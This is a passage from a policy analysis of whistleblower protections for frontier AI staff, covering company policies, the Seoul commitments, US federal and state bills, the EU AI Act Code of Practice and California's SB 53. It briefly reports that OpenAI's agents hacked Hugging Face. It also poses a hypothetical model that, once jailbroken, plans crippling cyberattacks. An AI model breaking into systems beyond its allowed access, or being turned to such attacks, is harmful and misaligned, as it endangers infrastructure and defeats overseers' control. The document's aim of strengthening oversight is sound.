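The policy explicitly covers only breaches of the RSP, and other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists two further routes for safety concerns, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting improvements. A person who reports anonymously gets a password to log in again and add documents or answer questions, and can use the platform from a private device or after leaving the company. But the report normally goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time of publication was Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and a cautious employee might wonder how independent he is. Anthropic has promised internal and external reviews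 of its compliance with the policy, and AIWI knew of no other frontier company that had publicly done so.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote into its RSP that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. At least two Seoul signatories had therefore used non-disparagement terms with departing staff before the summit, although nobody has reported that Anthropic threatened people's vested equity. A sentence in the Seoul text could have required a promise similar to Anthropic's from every signatory.

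The other large developers have disclosed much less. AIWI reported in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their policies. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, describes all three as providing "minimal disclosure", which can mean only a statement that a policy exists or a general promise not to retaliate. This doesn't establish who may report what to whom, or whether they can do so anonymously. The page also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked among the bottom three.

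xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had a policy but kept it private. Its explanation, in a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), was that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". The same is true of most staff policies, so it is an odd reason for secrecy. Zhipu.ai, now known as Z.ai, preferred not to answer, both then and in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that November.

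Microsoft is not among the six companies that AIWI rates. Its public code of conduct forbids retaliation and gives employees a compliance hotline that accepts anonymous reports. But this is a general code for a very large company, and an employee worried about a model's test results would have to hope that her report reached someone who understood it.

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish AI whistleblowing policies. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. The letter weakens the case for leaving reporting channels to companies, because it threatened legal action against people who had asked to read the company's whistleblowing policy.

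### A policy that the company can rewrite

Critics reply that a company can change or reinterpret its own policy whenever it likes. AIWI notes that an internal policy gives staff legally enforceable rights only if it states this explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim it. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", so they can dismiss someone without giving a reason. OpenAI chose to replace its three-page policy with a 13-page one, and could presumably choose to shorten it again.

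*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) gives a recent example. Two days after OpenAI's president signed the accord, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond their job mandates. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

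Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and none of these accounts involves a report through the Integrity Line. The case is still relevant because OpenAI both wrote the rules and applied them. Its policy protects reports to public authorities but treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. When an employee's job includes talking to an outside evaluator, the company decides afterwards which of those conversations it had authorised.

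Defenders could answer that these policies have improved through rewriting. OpenAI's became much more detailed within fifteen months, and a common clause negotiated by sixteen companies would probably have been vaguer and harder to update. Competition may also help. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, presented the revision as a move in a contest between the two companies. Once a policy is public, anyone can compare versions and notice if a company has weakened it.

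That last point holds only for companies that publish their policies. Before Anthropic released its policy, one of its employees argued in an online discussion that the document matters much less than whether staff see the channel as something they could really use, and that reviewing internal papers for release takes time. Both points are fair, but the burden looks small. AIWI's response to companies in general is that whistleblowing policies contain procedures, not trade secrets, and that companies such as Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs.

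The critics' objection also applies to the Seoul commitments. A clause on reporting channels would have given a dismissed engineer no more grounds to sue than OpenAI's policy does. Anyone who expects companies to break their promises has more reason to want a law than a longer pledge. A shared pledge would still have had advantages over company policies, because no single signatory could edit it and it would have covered the companies that have published no policy.

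## The case for legal protection instead of pledges

Suppose the Seoul commitments had banned retaliation, and a signatory then fired an engineer for telling the board that a new model had passed the company's risk threshold. She could tell reporters about the broken pledge, but she probably could not sue over it, because the company made it to governments and the public, not to her. The pledge alone would not require an agency to investigate or allow a judge to give her the job back.

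The main argument for a statute is that legislators can forbid companies from dismissing whistleblowers, choose an authority to hear complaints, decide who has to prove what, and set the compensation. They can also cancel contract terms that restrict reporting. According to Bullock and Arnold, this matters even where a court would refuse to enforce those terms, because the threat of a lawsuit can still keep someone quiet. A company could promise protection in its employment contracts, but it would then be choosing the terms on which its own staff could sue it.

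### What ordinary US law covers

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Congress has instead protected particular groups, often after a scandal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. Both laws protect people who report financial misconduct. Another statute covers railway workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions".

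An engineer at an AI company can use these laws only if one of them covers her concern. For example, one might cover a report that the company had misled investors.

Federal employees have broader protection because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers them when they disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A civil servant who tested the engineer's model in a government laboratory could therefore report the danger with more legal protection than the engineer would have.

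Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. That includes California's Labor Code, although SB 53 has since added protection for some reports of catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects private employees who report a practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They can report it to a supervisor or a public body, but they normally have to try to tell the employer before going to a public body. Illinois also seems to be an exception, because its general Whistleblower Act has used very similar language since January 2025.

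Both states also have frontier AI laws: New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower section, so a New York employee would rely on section 740. In Illinois, the general act would apply alongside SB 315. Neither state's law is much help to the many AI researchers who work in California.

### A dangerous release that may break no law

Bullock and Arnold describe a case that shows why the choice of legal test matters. A company trains a model that beats its rivals' latest releases. During a routine internal evaluation, evaluators find that, with a bit of jailbreaking (prompting that gets around a model's safeguards), the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks. They think these attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its employees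 believe are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model.

Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. Some US criminal laws are very broad, and an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster. The false statements would probably help the prosecution. Without them, the company would still have taken a large risk with other people's safety, but it would be harder to say which law it had broken.

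Suppose the engineer reports the test results in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires her. Under a "violation of law" test, she has to show that she reported a breach of some law, or at least had reasonable cause to believe there was one. Her lawyer would then have to search for a suitable statute, and she would have had to guess before reporting whether the lawyer would find one.

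Under a "substantial and specific danger" test, an employee can rely on what she knows by naming the model, describing what it did in testing and explaining why the safeguards are weak. When courts apply this test to federal employees, they consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. SB 53 sets a much higher threshold, since it counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion.

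The danger test has limits too. An employee who thinks the whole industry is moving recklessly fast would struggle to call that danger specific. Bullock and Arnold expect reports of "highly speculative future harms" would probably not qualify. The test would therefore exclude some concerns of the people who signed the right-to-warn letter, such as the eventual loss of human control over AI, unless they could tie those concerns to a particular system.

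Bullock and Arnold use Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999, to argue against waiting for the law to catch up with technology. At first it wasn't clear whether the service was legal. By the time the courts had decided, new services were using slightly different technology, and lower courts initially found those legal. The Supreme Court didn't intervene until 2005. An employee who wants to warn about a new model can't wait six years to find out whether what she reported was a crime.

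### The federal proposals

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025. Its original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass.

The same month, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much larger proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They published the 269-page text as a discussion draft, to get comments before introducing a bill. It covers safety audits, workforce policy and cybersecurity as well as whistleblowing.

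| | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The same |
| What they may report | Breaches of federal law related to AI; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of federal law related to AI; also the kinds of disclosure that the law protects for federal employees |
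| To whom | Regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general and Congress; inside the company, a supervisor or someone with authority to act | The same |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs | The same |
| Arbitration clauses | Cannot block a complaint or lawsuit | The same |

The U.S. Senate bill would protect anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting one of the listed problems, even if they are wrong. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The bill's provision on security lapses, which the House draft lacks, would cover a report like Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security at OpenAI.

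A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Many employment contracts have clauses that send disputes to arbitration, a private and often confidential process, but both texts would stop companies from using those clauses to keep her out of court.

The burden of proof may matter as much as the compensation. In both texts, it comes from a law that protects airline workers. The employee has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even if she had not made the report.

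A recent dispute shows why this could help. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said her dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the proposed rules, if she could show that her objections were protected and contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence for its explanation.

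S. 1792 covers contractors and provides meaningful remedies, but Sayidali and colleagues give these same features as reasons the defence-bill amendment is stronger. They say all three proposals use a reasonable-belief standard, protect reports inside and outside the company, and bar arbitration clauses that workers sign before a dispute arises.

The House draft is less clear about dangers that break no law. Its definition of an "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal law and related rules. The draft also covers disclosures that the federal employees' whistleblower law would protect, including those about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The drafters presumably wanted to give private workers the same protection, but a company's lawyers might argue that rules written for civil servants don't easily apply to a private business. S. 1792 avoids that argument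 by putting the danger test in its own definition, which also covers dangers to national security.

### What the proposals leave out

Sayidali and colleagues call the proposals an important first step but see three significant gaps. They argue that Congress could close each one with tools it has already used in other whistleblower laws. They think a good law should target the specific ways an industry silences its insiders.

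The texts leave some of those methods available. Daniel Kokotajlo had to choose between his equity in OpenAI and his freedom to criticise the company. S. 1792 would prevent a contract from taking away the rights that the bill creates, but those rights cover only reports to the authorities or inside the company. A non-disparagement agreement could still forbid someone in his position to criticise OpenAI in public. The ban on retaliation might not help either, because it applies to people punished for making a report, not for refusing to sign an agreement.

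Senator Grassley's case for the bill is narrower and fits its text better. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from making disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. The bill would make such restrictions unenforceable against a protected report. But it sets no fine for a company that keeps them in its contracts, and an employee who hasn't read the law might still think they apply. The securities regulator, by contrast, can fine companies for terms that discourage reports to it, as it did Foot Locker.

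The bills don't offer financial rewards like those the securities regulator pays whistleblowers. They also don't require companies to set up a hotline or an anonymous route to the board. So a law based on S. 1792 would provide the protection missing from the Seoul text, but not the missing internal reporting channel.

These bills do not include independent evaluators among the people to whom workers may safely report. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it fired in the autumn of 2026 was partly over contacts with outsiders. The bills would probably not have settled that dispute, because a private evaluator is neither a public authority nor a person inside the company.

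### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Bullock and Arnold thought in 2025 that S. 1792 was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. They cited bipartisan support and the lack of substantial industry opposition. A letter from 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, later urged the chair of the Senate's health and labour committee to support the bill.

Despite that support, the bill does not appear to have moved since it was referred to that committee in May 2025. Legisletter's bill tracker page *S. 1792* (2026), updated on 5 June 2026, still listed the referral as the latest action. If the bill has not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

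The amendment seemed to offer a quicker route. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists it as number 6115, one of several hundred that senators filed that day, and shows that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table". For a newly filed amendment, this means only that senators may call it up later, not that they have rejected it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the compromise between the two chambers. It is unconfirmed whether this version keeps the whistleblower amendment, so those protections cannot yet be counted as law.

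The Great American AI Act was at an earlier stage. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described it in July as a discussion draft still open for comment. Its sponsors do not appear to have introduced it since.

The FRONTIER Act is a separate federal proposal. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, in response to the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face.

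*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that the FRONTIER Act contains none of the House draft's whistleblower protections. The bill does create a confidential way to report incidents, open to any "member of the public". An engineer could use it to report her company, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her for it.

### Objections to a new law

California and New York already protect many whistleblowers, securities law covers some others, and the largest AI companies have policies against retaliation. But an employee's protection still depends on where she works and on whether a lawyer can find a law that her employer may have broken. A federal danger test would help most in the cases that these rules miss. It would duplicate existing protections in some other cases, but that seems a minor drawback.

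The burden on companies also looks modest. S. 1792 would only require them not to punish people who make lawful reports. Bullock and Arnold point out that companies would not have to file anything, follow a prescribed safety practice or delay a product. Even commentators who usually worry about regulation, such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reacted favourably to California's proposal for similar protections.

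This slightly understates the burden. Some employees will make weak complaints, and a few may report a danger because they expect to lose their jobs for other reasons. The company would have to defend itself in each case and meet a demanding standard of proof.

Leaks are a more serious concern, one that Joshua Achiam raised about the right-to-warn letter. S. 1792 limits the risk by protecting only lawful acts and leaving out disclosures to journalists, watchdog groups and competitors. But it allows reports to any member of Congress without setting up a secure channel for them. A specialist office with secure systems would be a safer place to send the details of a cyberattack.

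The hardest political objection concerns federal pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But he thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state AI laws.

For three years, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would exempt laws of general application, so California's Labor Code and New York's section 740 should survive. It is less clear whether the whistleblower protections in SB 53 would survive, because they belong to a law written for frontier AI developers. If they didn't, the draft's own protections would replace them and cover more workers. The draft's protections have no expiry date, so they would also outlast the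 three-year ban. Whistleblowers might therefore gain from the draft even if Bullock is right about its overall effect.

Under the FRONTIER Act, frontier AI employees in California could lose the protection they have under SB 53 and get no federal protection in return. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the sponsor's summary of the bill lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws it would override.

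Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a commentary, warns that the fight over pre-emption could derail federal legislation that the country needs. Whistleblower protection doesn't have to wait for that fight. S. 1792 has no clause overriding state law, and Obernolte, who has led efforts to pre-empt state AI rules, sponsored the House version of the bill.

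## What the EU Code of Practice and EU whistleblower law require

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive already gives an engineer at an AI company in Paris or Dublin much of the protection that the American bills propose. It has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed, also addresses whistleblowing, though less firmly than its drafts did.

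### How the Code works

The AI Act sets binding rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which in July 2025 meant those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples.

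The Act requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but is vague about how, and the Code supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

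Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to obey the Act either way. CSET describes the main incentive to sign as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), however, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing therefore gives a company a strong starting position, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can still challenge the company's compliance.

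### One duty and seven examples

Whistleblowing comes up in Measure 8.3, on promoting "a healthy risk culture". The measure's firm duty is a single sentence requiring signatories to promote such a culture and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them.

Everything about reporting is in the list that follows, which gives seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture:

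1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. The company allows clear communication about decisions on systemic risk, and lets people challenge them.
3. Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
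5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy for them to find, for example on its website.
7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

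The words "and/or" connect the items, so a signatory doesn't have to show all seven. If a company fired an engineer for warning the AI Office about a model, it would struggle to claim that its risk culture was healthy. Signatories have also agreed to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But the AI Office would have to argue about the company's culture as a whole, because the company never promised outright not to retaliate.

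Google and xAI both signed the chapter, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative reported in January 2026 that neither had published its whistleblowing policy. That alone does not breach the Code. Under the sixth indicator, publication is only one suggested way of making a policy available to workers, and making it available is itself only an example.

The Code is clearly better for whistleblowers than the Seoul commitments on one point, because it defines "insider threats". The Seoul text promises safeguards against these threats without defining them. Samwald and colleagues define them as "hostile operations" by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, or accidental leaks of a model. Their examples include "disgruntled employees", a term a company could stretch to cover whistleblowers, but a good-faith report to a regulator is hard to describe as a hostile operation.

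### How the drafts changed

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, included whistleblower protections among its governance measures (A&O Shearman, *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*, 2024). The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) each gave them a commitment of their own, but the final text did not.

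| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation | Commitment for companies with more than 50 employees | Commitment for companies of any size | Example of an indicator |
| Who benefits | People covered by the Whistleblower Directive | "Any worker" who informs the authorities about systemic risks | "Any person" who does so on reasonable grounds, with information from work for the company |
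| Internal channels | Commitment for companies with more than 50 employees | Example of a sign of healthy risk culture | Example of an indicator |
| Informing staff | Commitment to explain internal and external reporting | Commitment to tell workers each year about an AI Office mailbox, if one exists | Example: tell workers each year about the company's own policy |

The second draft restated the main duties in the Directive and suggested ways to measure compliance, such as an anonymous channel specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk. Some stakeholders objected that a summary could create legal confusion if its wording differed from the Directive's. Others, including several small companies and civil society groups, wanted to keep the reference.

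The drafters compromised in March. They moved the summary into a proposed recital, an introductory passage that explains a text without adding duties, and wrote a short new commitment against retaliation, which they called "modest". They wanted it partly because stakeholders had complained that the Directive does not apply to companies with fewer than 50 employees. In fact, only the Directive's duty to set up internal channels depends on a company's size, and its ban on retaliation covers small employers too.

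The final text improved on the third draft in some respects. Its phrase "any person" probably includes contractors and former staff as well as current workers. The ban on retaliation now names specific forms, including dismissal, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. The final text also drops the third draft's presumption that a company met the measure on risk culture if it followed certain general standards for risk management.

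It would be hard to call the result stronger, though, because the promise not to retaliate stopped being a promise.

 

The drafters explained their changes to the earlier versions, but the final chapter gives no reasons for this one. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, report that experts in the working groups complained that the Commission lacked transparency in the final months. They list the "removal of the whistleblower protection" among the most notable late changes, argue that it weakens oversight, and want the protection restored when the Code is reviewed, by 2027 at the latest. They are right that the commitment has gone, but "removal" is too strong because the wording remains among the indicators.

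Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that a group of members of the European Parliament protested against last-minute changes to public transparency and risk assessment. The technology industry association CCIA Europe complained that the final Code was still too prescriptive.

### The Whistleblower Directive

A recital in the chapter confirms that Measure 8.3 does not affect companies' obligations under the Directive. Those obligations are binding whether or not a company signs the Code.

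A directive requires EU countries to pass their own laws, so the engineer in Paris would rely on the French one. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. Protection against retaliation on this basis began on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Before then, the Directive protected someone who reported a breach of the AI Act only if the same conduct also broke rules the Directive already covered, such as those on data protection.

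Companies with at least 50 workers must have a secure and confidential internal reporting channel. An impartial person or department has to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The engineer can go straight to a public authority without using this channel first, whereas under New York's section 740 an employee is normally expected to try her employer first.

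The Directive protects current and former employees, job applicants, trainees, volunteers, contractors, shareholders and board members who learned of a breach through work. It also protects colleagues who help them report. Reporters must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach the Directive covers, but they keep their protection if they turn out to be wrong.

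A whistleblower who goes to court has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had other, justified grounds. This is more favorable to her than the American proposals, under which she would first have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. She also can't sign these rights away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop her from making a protected report.

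Article 15 of the Directive protects public disclosure in narrower circumstances. The engineer could go to the press if she had already reported to an authority, whether or not she had reported internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The time limit is normally three months, or six in justified cases for a report to an authority. She could go to the press immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach might be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or have little chance of working.

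The imminent release of a model capable of crippling attacks on power grids might well meet the danger condition. But the engineer would have to make that judgement herself, and a court might disagree after she had lost her job.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its own channel for external reporting on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office launches whistleblower tool to report AI Act breaches*. People could therefore use it to report breaches of the AI Act for eight months before Article 87 protected them from retaliation.

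The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of certain other AI systems that the AI Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where they can follow a report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

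That inbox matters because the first report of a technical problem will rarely contain everything an investigator needs. If the engineer writes that a safeguard is easy to get around, the AI Office will probably want to know which version of the model she tested and how.

Members of the public have a separate complaint tool, but they have to identify themselves to use it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes another channel, for companies that build products on someone else's model. They can use it if they think the model's provider has failed to meet its obligations, for instance on cybersecurity or incident reporting.

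### Who signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

CSET reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code and that Meta had announced it would not sign. The four supporters signed, as did Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers whistleblowing. In September 2025, Torchio and Goodger counted one refusal among the largest companies. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, and its staff in EU countries have the same rights under the Directive as other companies' staff.

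The rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems, have a model taken off the market and impose fines, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

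Later changes to the timetable do not appear to have delayed the whistleblower protections. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for some high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive areas of life, until December 2027. Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products were postponed until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Neither Xinhua nor Gao mentions a delay to Article 87.

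The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff that summer, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Torchio and Goodger had already urged it to hire more technical experts, noting that the UK's AI Security Institute had 250 employees.

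A small regulator depends on what other people tell it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Gao reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Code gives signatories up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved, but an insider could use the whistleblower tool on the first day.

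The AI Office can fine companies for breaching the AI Act's rules on models, but penalties for retaliation come from the national laws that implement the Directive. If the engineer's report revealed a serious breach, her company might owe the EU a very large fine, but she would still have to seek compensation for herself in a national court.

### Staff abroad and dangers that break no rule

Many of the people who build frontier models work in California. The Directive operates through the laws of EU countries, so a researcher hired and fired in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law, including California's SB 53, even if she reported a breach involving a model sold in Europe.

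She can probably still use the AI Office's tool. The Commission's page requires a professional connection to the provider but sets no condition about where a person works. Anonymity would be her main protection, but it might not last. If only five people saw a test result, her managers could guess who had reported it.

CSET thinks the Code could have effects worldwide, since a company is unlikely to pay for a separate model just to avoid following European rules elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for testing and safeguards but less so for the treatment of staff, because a company can easily vary its employment policies by country, as OpenAI does with its whistleblowing policy.

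Article 87 is also limited to infringements of the AI Act and doesn't cover dangers as such. The gap is smaller than in most American law, because the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Suppose the engineer's company releases a model whose risks exceed the company's own threshold. Under the Code, as CSET explains, providers should release a model only when all its systemic risks are at levels they defined in advance as acceptable. Her report would therefore be good evidence that the company had broken a binding law, whereas under the Seoul commitments it would show only a broken pledge. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

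Some concerns would still be hard to frame as infringements. Providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so an engineer who thinks her company's thresholds are reckless may not be able to point to one. She could have the same difficulty with a model that the company uses only internally. Torchio and Goodger criticise the Code for including too few measures for such models, and note that regulators receive full reports only when a model is released.

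The third draft's commitment would have been most useful in these cases. It covered information about systemic risks, whether or not the company had broken a rule, and it protected "any worker" without mentioning where they worked. Loss of control over AI is one of the four risks every signatory has to assess, so a warning about it could have qualified. Like a Seoul pledge, the commitment would probably have given a dismissed engineer no grounds to sue, but the AI Office could have told the company it had broken a specific promise.

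## What California's SB 53 requires

A researcher in San Francisco who is fired for warning about a model has to rely mainly on California law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became part of that law on 1 January 2026. It protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if their company has broken no law, and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Both ideas come from an earlier bill that would have protected more people.

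### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was already before the California legislature when the right-to-warn letter came out in June 2024. Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill by quoting the letter.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* had a broad whistleblower section. Its definition of "employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of "critical harm" from the most expensive models. Employees could have gone to the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Developers would also have had to offer an anonymous internal channel, open to their contractors' staff,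 and keep its records for seven years.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection, which had little to do with whistleblowing, was that the bill regulated the largest models regardless of how people used them. He then commissioned a report from experts, who observed in June 2025 that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. They suggested that policymakers consider protecting a wider range of whistleblower reports.

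Wiener tried again in January 2025, when he introduced SB 53. The amended text of 27 February, *California Senate Bill SB53* (California Legislature, 2025), added a chapter on whistleblowers. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed in April protected all employees of covered developers. A later analysis for the California Legislature described protection for contractors too.

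The bill changed again between 2 and 5 September, days before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the removal of contractors among several amendments meant to "address opposition concerns". It noted that the bill would therefore not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The amendments also limited the bill's special protections to employees with certain safety responsibilities. Newsom signed the amended bill on 29 September.

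| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, March 2025 version | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report dangers | Employees and corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical harm | All employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Size of the danger | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
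| Authorities | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General or federal authorities | Attorney General or federal authorities |
| Who must run an anonymous channel | All developers covered by the bill | All developers covered by the bill | Only developers with revenue above $500 million |

The final text is broader in one respect, because it lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. But the March version covered the risk of any sufficiently destructive cyberattack, while the enacted law covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

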